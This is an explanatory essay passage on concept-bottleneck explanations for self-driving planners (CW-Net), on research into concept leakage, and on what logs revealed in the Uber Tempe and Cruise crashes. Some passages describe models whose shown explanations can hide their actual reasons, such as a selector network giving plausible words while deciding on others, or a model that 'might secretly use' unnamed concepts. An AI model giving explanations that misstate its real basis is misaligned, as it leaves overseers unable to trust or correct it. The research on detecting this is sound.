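The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car drove off.

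Moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone, so this test didn't cleanly separate the two explanations. Moving the parked vehicles instead would have separated them better. More importantly, the preprint used a different version of CW-Net here, in which the concept values are computed alongside the planner's scoring but don't feed into it. The values could change with the planner's behaviour without causing it, so the argument from the formula doesn't apply to this event.

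At another site, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, with no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place, and the concept value and speed followed almost the same course as before.

The cone was therefore not needed for the stop. "Approaching stopped vehicle" described the road incorrectly, but it may still have described the planner correctly, as "low risk because of asthma" did the pneumonia model. But removing the cone doesn't prove that this concept caused the stop, since another concept's value may have changed at the same moment. Researchers could check by holding the stopped-vehicle value low and seeing whether the planner then chose to drive on. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that CW-Net can't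 explain why it treats a scene as one with a stopped vehicle, and what raised the value on that stretch of road remains unknown.

In the last situation, the driver approached a cyclist several times and the car always stopped safely, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A rule-based safety system outside the planner had overridden it and stopped the car.

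CW-Net's values correctly indicated that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, but they couldn't explain why the car stopped, because the planner didn't cause the stop. An explanation can be faithful to one component without explaining the vehicle's behavior, so engineers also need to know which component's command reached the brakes.

### What drivers learned from the values

Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study with 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and a control group saw a generic one. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group. The difference was about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings, a large effect.

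The result shows that the explanations can lead people to drop a wrong belief, but a convincing false explanation might have lowered the ratings just as much. The researchers also chose situations in which the explanation was useful. If the classifier is right only 23% of the time when it reports a concept, a driver in ordinary traffic would also see many false detections.

Asking people to predict the car's behaviour is a better test, since a false explanation is less likely to help them. According to MIT News, the researchers also ran larger online studies with real situations from Las Vegas roads, and CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions.

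### The same choices for different reasons

CW-Net learned to copy the original planner's choices and nearly matches its driving, but the two may choose for different reasons. Suppose the original planner follows the brake-light rule from the 100 logged scenes, and engineers make a new planner by adding a bottleneck with a single concept, "pedestrian ahead". Pedestrians and brake lights always appear together in the log, so the new planner can copy every choice. Its explanation would be faithful to its own mechanism but wrong about the original planner's.

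This matters a great deal if engineers use CW-Net's values to diagnose the original planner, but little if the car drives with CW-Net installed, because the planner with the bottleneck is then the one that needs explaining. The preprint presents CW-Net as a way to explain black-box planners, which could refer to either planner.

The two planners share everything up to the encoder *E*. If *E* receives no information about cyclists, as in the road test, neither planner can respond to them. So CW-Net can sometimes reveal that the original planner lacks certain information, even if it can't show how that planner used the information it received.

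### How concept values can carry more than their names

The formula guarantees that the choice depends only on the concept values, but a value can contain information about more than its named concept, which researchers call leakage. For example, the value for "close to cyclist" can also contain information about the traffic light, the car's speed or the planner's preferred path.

CW-Net's task makes some leakage likely. Suppose a planner has two concepts and is choosing between three paths in a scene with a cyclist and no stopped vehicle. These facts are the same whichever path the car takes. If the concept values expressed only these facts, they would be the same for every path, so every path would get the same score and the planner couldn't choose. In the table, each value also includes one hundredth of the original planner's score, and the new final layer adds the two values.

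| Candidate path | Original score | Close to cyclist | Approaching stopped vehicle | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Slow down | 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Stop | 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The car slows down, and the screen shows 73% for the cyclist and 13% for the stopped vehicle. If we edit the cyclist out and the first column falls to 0.11, 0.13 and 0.12, the car still slows down, although a passenger reading the original screen would conclude that it slowed for the cyclist. The concept values determined the choice, as the formula requires, but the part that decided it was a copy of the original score, which may have depended on something else.

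Correcting the values doesn't help either. If a user sets the cyclist to 1 and the stopped vehicle to 0 for every path, all three paths score 1 and the planner has no basis for choosing.

CW-Net does not necessarily leak this much. Some of its concepts can legitimately differ between paths, because a path that steers wide of a cyclist stays farther from them. But concepts that describe the type of scene can hardly distinguish a smooth path from a jerky one, and the planner must choose among 146 candidates. The layers before the bottleneck also make the original score easy to copy, because Motional had trained them so that one final layer could compute it. An almost unchanged driving score is therefore both a success and a reason to look for leakage.

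Users might not see leakage on the screen. In the preprint's formula, the final layer receives the classifier's raw output in log odds, while the screen shows percentages. If the log odds for a cyclist concept are −6 for one path and −9 for another, the percentages are about 0.25% and 0.01%. Both would look like "no cyclist" to the driver, but the final layer could treat the two paths very differently.

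### Digits, X-rays and birds

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed leakage with two concepts that should have been useless. They trained a network to output the probabilities that a handwritten digit was a 4 and that it was a 5, using a dataset that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two probabilities. Both true answers were always "no", so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

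The researchers trained the first network before the second, so training had not encouraged it to help tell odd digits from even ones. The information leaked because a probability also reflects how close a picture is to counting as a 4, which varies with the shape of the digit even when the answer is always no.

In another experiment, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two facts reached an AUC of 0.875. When Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concepts and the final answer together, the AUC rose to 0.999, so the two concept values must have carried information about the missing fact.

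Leakage seems to get worse when a model learns its concepts and its final output together. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues graded arthritis in X-rays through a bottleneck with one medical concept, and repeated this for ten concepts. When the grade was predicted from the concept's true value, the typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the grade together had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as with all ten concepts (0.42), whichever concept they used. Models that learned the two steps separately had errors much closer to those from the true values. This finding is directly relevant to CW-Net because Kenny and colleagues trained its two new layers together.

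The most thorough recent audit concerns CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs that is the standard test for concept bottlenecks. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify 200 species from the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas the accuracy reported for concept bottleneck models is commonly above 70%.

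Some of that gap may be legitimate, because only one person annotated each photograph and a network can detect differences that a yes-or-no label leaves out. To find out where the rest came from, Saralajew and colleagues made each concept value depend on only a small patch of the photograph. The accuracy a classifier could reach using these values fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. Most of the extra information had therefore come from a large part of the bird and its surroundings, not just the wing or beak named in the concept.

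### Measuring and preventing leakage

A common measure compares how much the predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives it as

leakage of concept *i* = max(0, [*I*(*cᵢ*, *y*) − *I*(*cᵢ**, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer *y*, *I*(*cᵢ*, *y*) is how much of it the predicted value removes, and *I*(*cᵢ**, *y*) is how much the true value removes. In the digit experiment, the true value is always "no" and removes no uncertainty, so any information a predicted value carries about whether the digit is odd or even counts as leakage.

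A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The score measures what the concept values contain, so researchers also have to check whether the answer depends on those values.

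An obvious remedy is to round every concept value to yes or no, but this usually lowers accuracy. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, rounds the values and tries to recover the lost accuracy with a model that learns which concepts tend to occur together. When a user confirms a black crown, for example, the model treats a black throat as more likely too. It identified 72.4% of the birds in CUB, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck, and Park reports no leakage.

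Rounding doesn't remove every kind of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a lot of information about a picture. Ten such concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 species its own.

CUB's usual labels encourage this. Earlier researchers gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, so a photograph can carry a label for leg colour even if grass hides the legs. A network can then recognise the species from the whole bird and output the concepts that go with it, which reverses the order the bottleneck is supposed to enforce. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, and argue that a model can score well above that only by using cues to the species. Park's model got 96% of the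 concepts right, so if it learned from the usual labels, this argument applies to it too.

Other remedies act during training. Engineers can train the concept classifier and the final layer separately, as Margeloiu and colleagues recommend, or penalise concept values for carrying extra information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty substantially lowered two leakage scores, even after the researchers removed many of the concepts. De Santis, whose group builds bottlenecks from concepts it discovers after training, explained to MIT News why the problem persists. Training rewards performance, so a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

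### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Any list of concepts that is practical to label will leave out something the task needs, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate and people won't use it. The paper recommends aiming for benign leakage instead, in which the extra information fills the gaps in the list but stays separate from the named concepts, so that correcting a concept still has the right effect.

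To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga inserts the true concept values during training and penalises the model if its answer is still wrong. One model trained this way had 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed values. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model that used the 22 concepts with little leakage, and it responded better to corrections. The two models also weighted the concepts similarly, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five most important values for each species. Two separately trained copies of the less leaky model shared 4.5.

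This is good evidence that leakage needn't make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answers. Five large weights can match while 500 small ones together determine the result, and the gap in accuracy means that the two models gave different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but replies that they are still useful. That is reasonable for a user who wants to correct a bird classifier, but someone who wants to know why a car didn't brake needs to know whether the reason was among the named concepts or in the unnamed part.

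### Whether a unit's name gives its meaning

Even without leakage from other sources, a value called "close to cyclist" may not respond to cyclists. Wentworth makes the point in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* with a textbook diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, and both can make the pavement wet. The model would make exactly the same calculations if we replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, even though the words make the diagram look easy to interpret. The same diagram could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. To interpret the model, we would have to find out what each variable corresponds to in the world, which the labels don't help us check.

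CW-Net's computation doesn't depend on its labels either, so the car would drive the same way if engineers renamed "close to cyclist" as "concept 3". But the names are not arbitrary, because the classifier learned each concept from labelled scenes. We can test how well each name fits, and the preprint's figures suggest that the names often fit poorly. If a value is usually high when the concept is present, but about three of every four detections are false, it responds to something broader than its name suggests.

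One reader of Wentworth's essay replied that its title is too strong, since a model with five unlabelled variables is easier to work out than one with 5,000. A bottleneck has this advantage because researchers can test a short list of concepts one by one, which they can't do for every number inside the planner.

High accuracy would not show what a value depends on either. When Saralajew and colleagues trained concept values that each depended on one small patch of the image, many of the values for body, wing and tail concepts used the bird's head. For another common design, they hid the part of the bird that a concept named, and the concept's value barely changed. A value for "close to cyclist" could likewise depend on a cycle lane or a certain kind of street. Engineers could test this by adding a cyclist to the planner's input and removing one, while keeping everything else the same.

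Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how an explanation can be faithful by design and still mislead. They consider text classifiers in which one network selects a few words and a second network produces an answer from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second network receives no other input. Kenny and colleagues make the same argument for CW-Net.

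But the first network can make the decision itself. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. Suppose the first network has learned to treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, but has also learned to select the kind of words people give as reasons. It selects "disappointed", and the second network answers "negative". The selected word did produce the answer, but if the film had been about Hawaii, the first network would have selected something else. In CW-Net, the layers before the bottleneck could likewise choose a path and then pass on concept values that lead to it.

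The pattern of selected words can also encode the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this with news articles in four categories. They trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected words. It predicted the models' answers 35–42% of the time for three kinds of model, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the models used the positions, but nothing in their design prevented it.

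Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to require, beyond causal accuracy, that the process work the way people will naturally assume when they read the explanation. For CW-Net, most people would assume that "close to cyclist" on the screen means that a cyclist affected the path, but the formula guarantees only that a number with that name affected it.

### The case for models that are interpretable by design

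The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a widely discussed 2019 paper that building interpretable models is worth the trouble, though these problems might suggest otherwise. She criticized the practice of using a black box for important decisions and adding explanations afterwards. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case could replace it, but one that is simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which.

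Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already meaningful. In one of the paper's examples, a few short rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used. Anyone can apply such rules by hand and check that they work as stated, because people can verify the inputs.

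CW-Net meets only part of this standard. Its last step is fairly easy to inspect, but the concept values it uses come from a large network that nobody can read. With this kind of bottleneck, explaining why the planner chose a path requires explaining why the concepts had the values they did, and the stop beside the cone shows how hard that can be.

Rudin's argument may apply better to this planner than to most neural networks, since its input is already a list of objects with positions and speeds rather than millions of pixels. Engineers could compute concepts such as "close to cyclist" directly from that list, for example as the distance between a candidate path and the nearest cyclist. The name would then be accurate by definition, as long as the perception system was right, and the value would differ from path to path, as it should. But the planner learned from 80 hours of human driving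 because engineers can't write down everything that good drivers do, and a short list of such calculations might leave out whatever makes the learned planner drive well.

Engineers could measure this loss by giving the planner only the calculated concepts and comparing its driving with CW-Net's. They would no longer need the learned values if it drove equally well, but if it drove much worse, the difference would show how much information CW-Net's values contain beyond those calculations.

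## Crash investigations: which recorded outputs were causes

After a crash, investigators can often read what the car's software recorded beforehand, such as the label it gave an object, the path it predicted for that object and the manoeuvre it chose. Only some of these outputs affect what the car does next. In two well-documented crashes, investigators could tell which ones did because engineers had written the rules that connected one component to the next.

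### Changing labels in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 72 kilometres an hour, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

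| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
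| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally had the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

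Suppose a system records a person 6 metres from the car's lane and, half a second later, 5.3 metres from it. From these two positions, it can calculate a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that the person will reach the lane in just under four seconds. If the system changes the person's label in between and discards the first position, it can't calculate a speed.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the Uber car planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, it no longer could, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision. Braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been looking down,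 took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The recorded speeds show that a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could have prevented the crash without emergency braking. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach that limit. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 40.

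The labels count as causes because the prediction component used them, by rules that engineers could inspect. Engineers can also use these rules to work out what a different label would have done. If the system had kept the label "bicycle", it would have kept predicting that she would travel along the next lane rather than cross. The system did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but if it had kept the label "pedestrian", it might have predicted a crossing from her movement. The rules don't explain why the perception system labelled her a vehicle.

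The car's speed is a less reliable clue to whether it was responding to the pedestrian. It fell from 72 to 65 kilometres an hour between 3.9 and 0.2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that the car had begun to slow down for a right turn at the next junction.

The labels explain the car's behaviour, which only partly explains the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

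### A wrong impact type in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her at 30 kilometres an hour and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise published a law firm's report on the crash and a partly redacted technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy (Cruise, 2024).

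Exponent traced the second movement through these steps:

1. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg.
2. The software therefore had the wrong position for her, and the collision system recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
3. A side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane, not an emergency stop.
4. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position.
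5. The robotaxi pulled forward to find another place to stop.

These rules also predict what would have happened if the recorded values had been different:

| Recorded impact | Lane edge on the map | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Front | right or wrong | emergency stop |
| Side | right | stay in place |
| Side | wrong | pull forward |

Exponent calls the wrong impact type the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Under the rules, correcting either one should have kept the robotaxi where it was, so both were causes of the movement. It still makes sense to concentrate on the impact type because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, map errors are inevitable and such a system has to cope with them. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise's recall concerned the collision detection system and affected software on 950 vehicles.

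Cruise's software, like Uber's in Tempe, failed to label the pedestrian consistently, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the second movement. After a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian, so losing the "pedestrian" label did not affect its response. Investigators needed to know this rule, as well as the labels, to reach that conclusion.

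Cruise's software also produced useful information that it did not act on. Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. The planner checked whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path, but not whether they would hit each other. Later, the software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs under the robotaxi but did not track them. The robotaxi finally stopped because her body was resisting its movement and one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, though a bystander might have thought it stopped because it had detected her.

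Koopman and Exponent draw different conclusions from these records. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian after the Nissan threw her into the lane. Koopman replies that the robotaxi could have. Exponent itself calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. They disagree about whether to compare the robotaxi with a human driver or with what its sensors and brakes could do, and that can't be settled from the crash records.

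Koopman also criticises the robotaxi's earlier decision to speed up from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while the pedestrian was walking across its lane. It sped up because a learned model predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. This prediction is a readable cause of the acceleration, but the model was a neural network, so no written rule explains how it made that prediction.

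### Detections that the planner never receives

In a system trained end to end, engineers train perception and planning together, and the planner may not use the detections that people see on a screen. In *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024), for example, one part of the network turns the camera images into a shared set of numbers that describes the scene from above. Separate modules use these numbers to draw the map, predict how other road users will move, and plan the car's path. None of these modules receives another's output.

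Weng and colleagues note that, while the car is driving, engineers can switch off the modules that produce the readable outputs to make the system faster. The planner still works because it needs only the shared numbers and a high-level command such as "turn left". Switching off these modules is an ablation, and by design it can't change the path.

If the Uber car had worked this way, its log could have contained the same labels. They would not have caused the car's failure to brake, because the planner would never have received them. A fault in the shared numbers might have made both the labels and the path wrong, or they might have been wrong for unrelated reasons.

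The readable modules matter during training. Weng and colleagues found that the planner performed best when the network also learned to predict how individual road users would move, predict which space would be occupied, and draw the map. Learning these tasks changes numbers that the planner also uses, which affects every later plan. This helps explain why the planner drives well in general, but it doesn't show that detecting a pedestrian caused a particular stop.

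Weng and colleagues write that their design does not compromise on interpretability. That is true if interpretability means that people can view detections alongside the plan. But neither displaying a detection nor decoding a concept from a planner's internal activity shows that the planner used that information.

Other end-to-end systems differ in whether the planner receives the final outputs of perception. In UniAD and VAD, it receives internal values from the perception modules but not the final detections, while in OccNet it receives final outputs. A crash investigator would therefore need to know how the modules in the particular system are connected, even if the screens of all three looked the same.

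### Replaying the log with one object removed

An investigator can test a suspected cause without a written rule by changing the log and running the software again. To find out whether a car braked for a pedestrian, the investigator would:

1. run the software from the crash on the unchanged log and check that it makes the recorded decision again;
2. remove the pedestrian from the log and leave everything else the same;
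3. run the software again and compare the two plans;
4. remove something else of similar size, as a check that the editing itself doesn't change the plan.

In a modular system, the investigator can delete the pedestrian from the list of objects that the planner receives. An end-to-end planner has no such list, so the investigator has to remove the pedestrian from every camera image, as in the tests on driving VLAs, and from the lidar and radar data.

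The replay also needs the exact software, map and settings from the crash. If the planner uses random numbers, the investigator must reuse the same ones or repeat each run many times. The replay should include every component that can control the car. In the road test with the cyclist, replaying the planner alone would have left out the separate safety system that stopped the car.

The edit has to begin before the car responded to the pedestrian, because otherwise the car's recorded speed would still reflect that response. The replay becomes less reliable once the new plan would have put the car somewhere else, because the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have detected, and other road users might also have behaved differently. The first change in the plan is therefore better evidence than what the replay shows several seconds later. Working out what would have happened by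 then requires a simulator.

If removing the pedestrian alone does not change the plan, the investigator should also remove the pedestrian together with any other possible cause, such as a red light, since either may have been enough to produce the plan.

For Tempe, the result of such a replay can be predicted from the written rules. Without the pedestrian, the car should still slow down for its right turn, but it should no longer plan to steer around an object 1.5 seconds before the recorded time of impact. For San Francisco, removing the pedestrian would leave signs of an impact with no object to explain them, so changing the recorded impact from "side" to "front" would be a better test of the second movement.

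At the NTSB's request, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, according to the agency's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The newer version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. In Uber's simulation, this prevented the crash.

This is evidence that the new software would have handled the scene better, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. Among other changes, Uber had made the system keep an object's earlier positions, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and removed the one-second delay. Since the new software also labelled her correctly, the old rule about changed labels might not have applied. To test that rule, Uber would have had to rerun the original software with only the rule changed.

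### What automated vehicles must record

A replay is possible only if the car has stored enough data. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. It has two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to fit two international agreements. According to UN News (2026), the rules require each vehicle to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight.

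GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a working document on what this system must store. It must log the times of events such as someone switching the driving system on or off, the car leaving the conditions it was designed for, and the car falling back to a safer state. Around a collision or similar trigger, it must also store a continuous record of the car's motion and sensor information. These requirements do not include the reasons for a decision.

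A proposed correction to the draft regulation required camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In Tempe, that window would have covered the whole period from first detection to impact. In San Francisco, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, and the robotaxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. If first contact had been the only trigger, the images would have missed both moments.

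Images would not have revealed the changing labels in Tempe either, because investigators need a record of the software's internal states to see them. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changes to the draft's provisions on "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). A list of detected objects is an internal state, and in a modular system it may be what the planner uses. In a system like PARA-Drive, the list would show what the car could have displayed, but not what the planner received. An investigator would need the sensor data and the software to learn more.

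Near misses could be as informative as crashes, since the same fault may cause many of them before anyone gets hurt. In March 2026, the working group was still discussing how to define near misses and what recording them would contribute to safety. In CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), car suppliers object that requiring non-essential data would needlessly raise cloud storage costs.

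### An account of each decision, or evidence from the whole fleet

Some people would say the public deserves an explanation whenever an automated car hurts someone. The injured person has an interest in knowing why, and so does anyone who shares the road with cars running the same software. The Cruise investigation identified a specific fault and led to a recall, which a crash rate alone could not have done.

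The case also shows that a company can release data without explaining it. In meetings with regulators the day after the crash, Cruise employees tried to show a 45-second video that included the dragging, but in most of the meetings they did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept regulators in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. The law firm concluded in its report, which Cruise accepted, that relying on a video instead of explaining the facts was fundamentally flawed.

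Others would argue that the public is mainly owed evidence that the cars are safe. A planner can be safer than human drivers even if nobody can explain its individual decisions, and a convincing explanation doesn't make a dangerous car safer. The new UN rules lean toward this view. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring of cars in use, and less on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

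Statistics on rare events take a long time to collect. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 300 million miles without one. The fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. A major software update could make some of those miles irrelevant.

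Such figures can miss a flaw like the one in Uber's software, which was unprepared for a person crossing away from a crosswalk. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The fleet had also driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. None of this revealed the flaw, but an engineer could have found it by reading the software's rules or staging one such crossing on a test track.

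Fleet statistics are the better basis for deciding whether to allow a system on the road, because a detailed account of one decision doesn't show how often the system fails. After a serious crash, the public should also get a tested explanation. It would help to require manufacturers to keep the exact software and enough sensor data for a replay, and to let independent investigators run it. Uber ran its own replay after the Tempe crash, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise provided. Requiring the car to write a reason for every decision would not provide a tested explanation, because the planner may not use the written reason.
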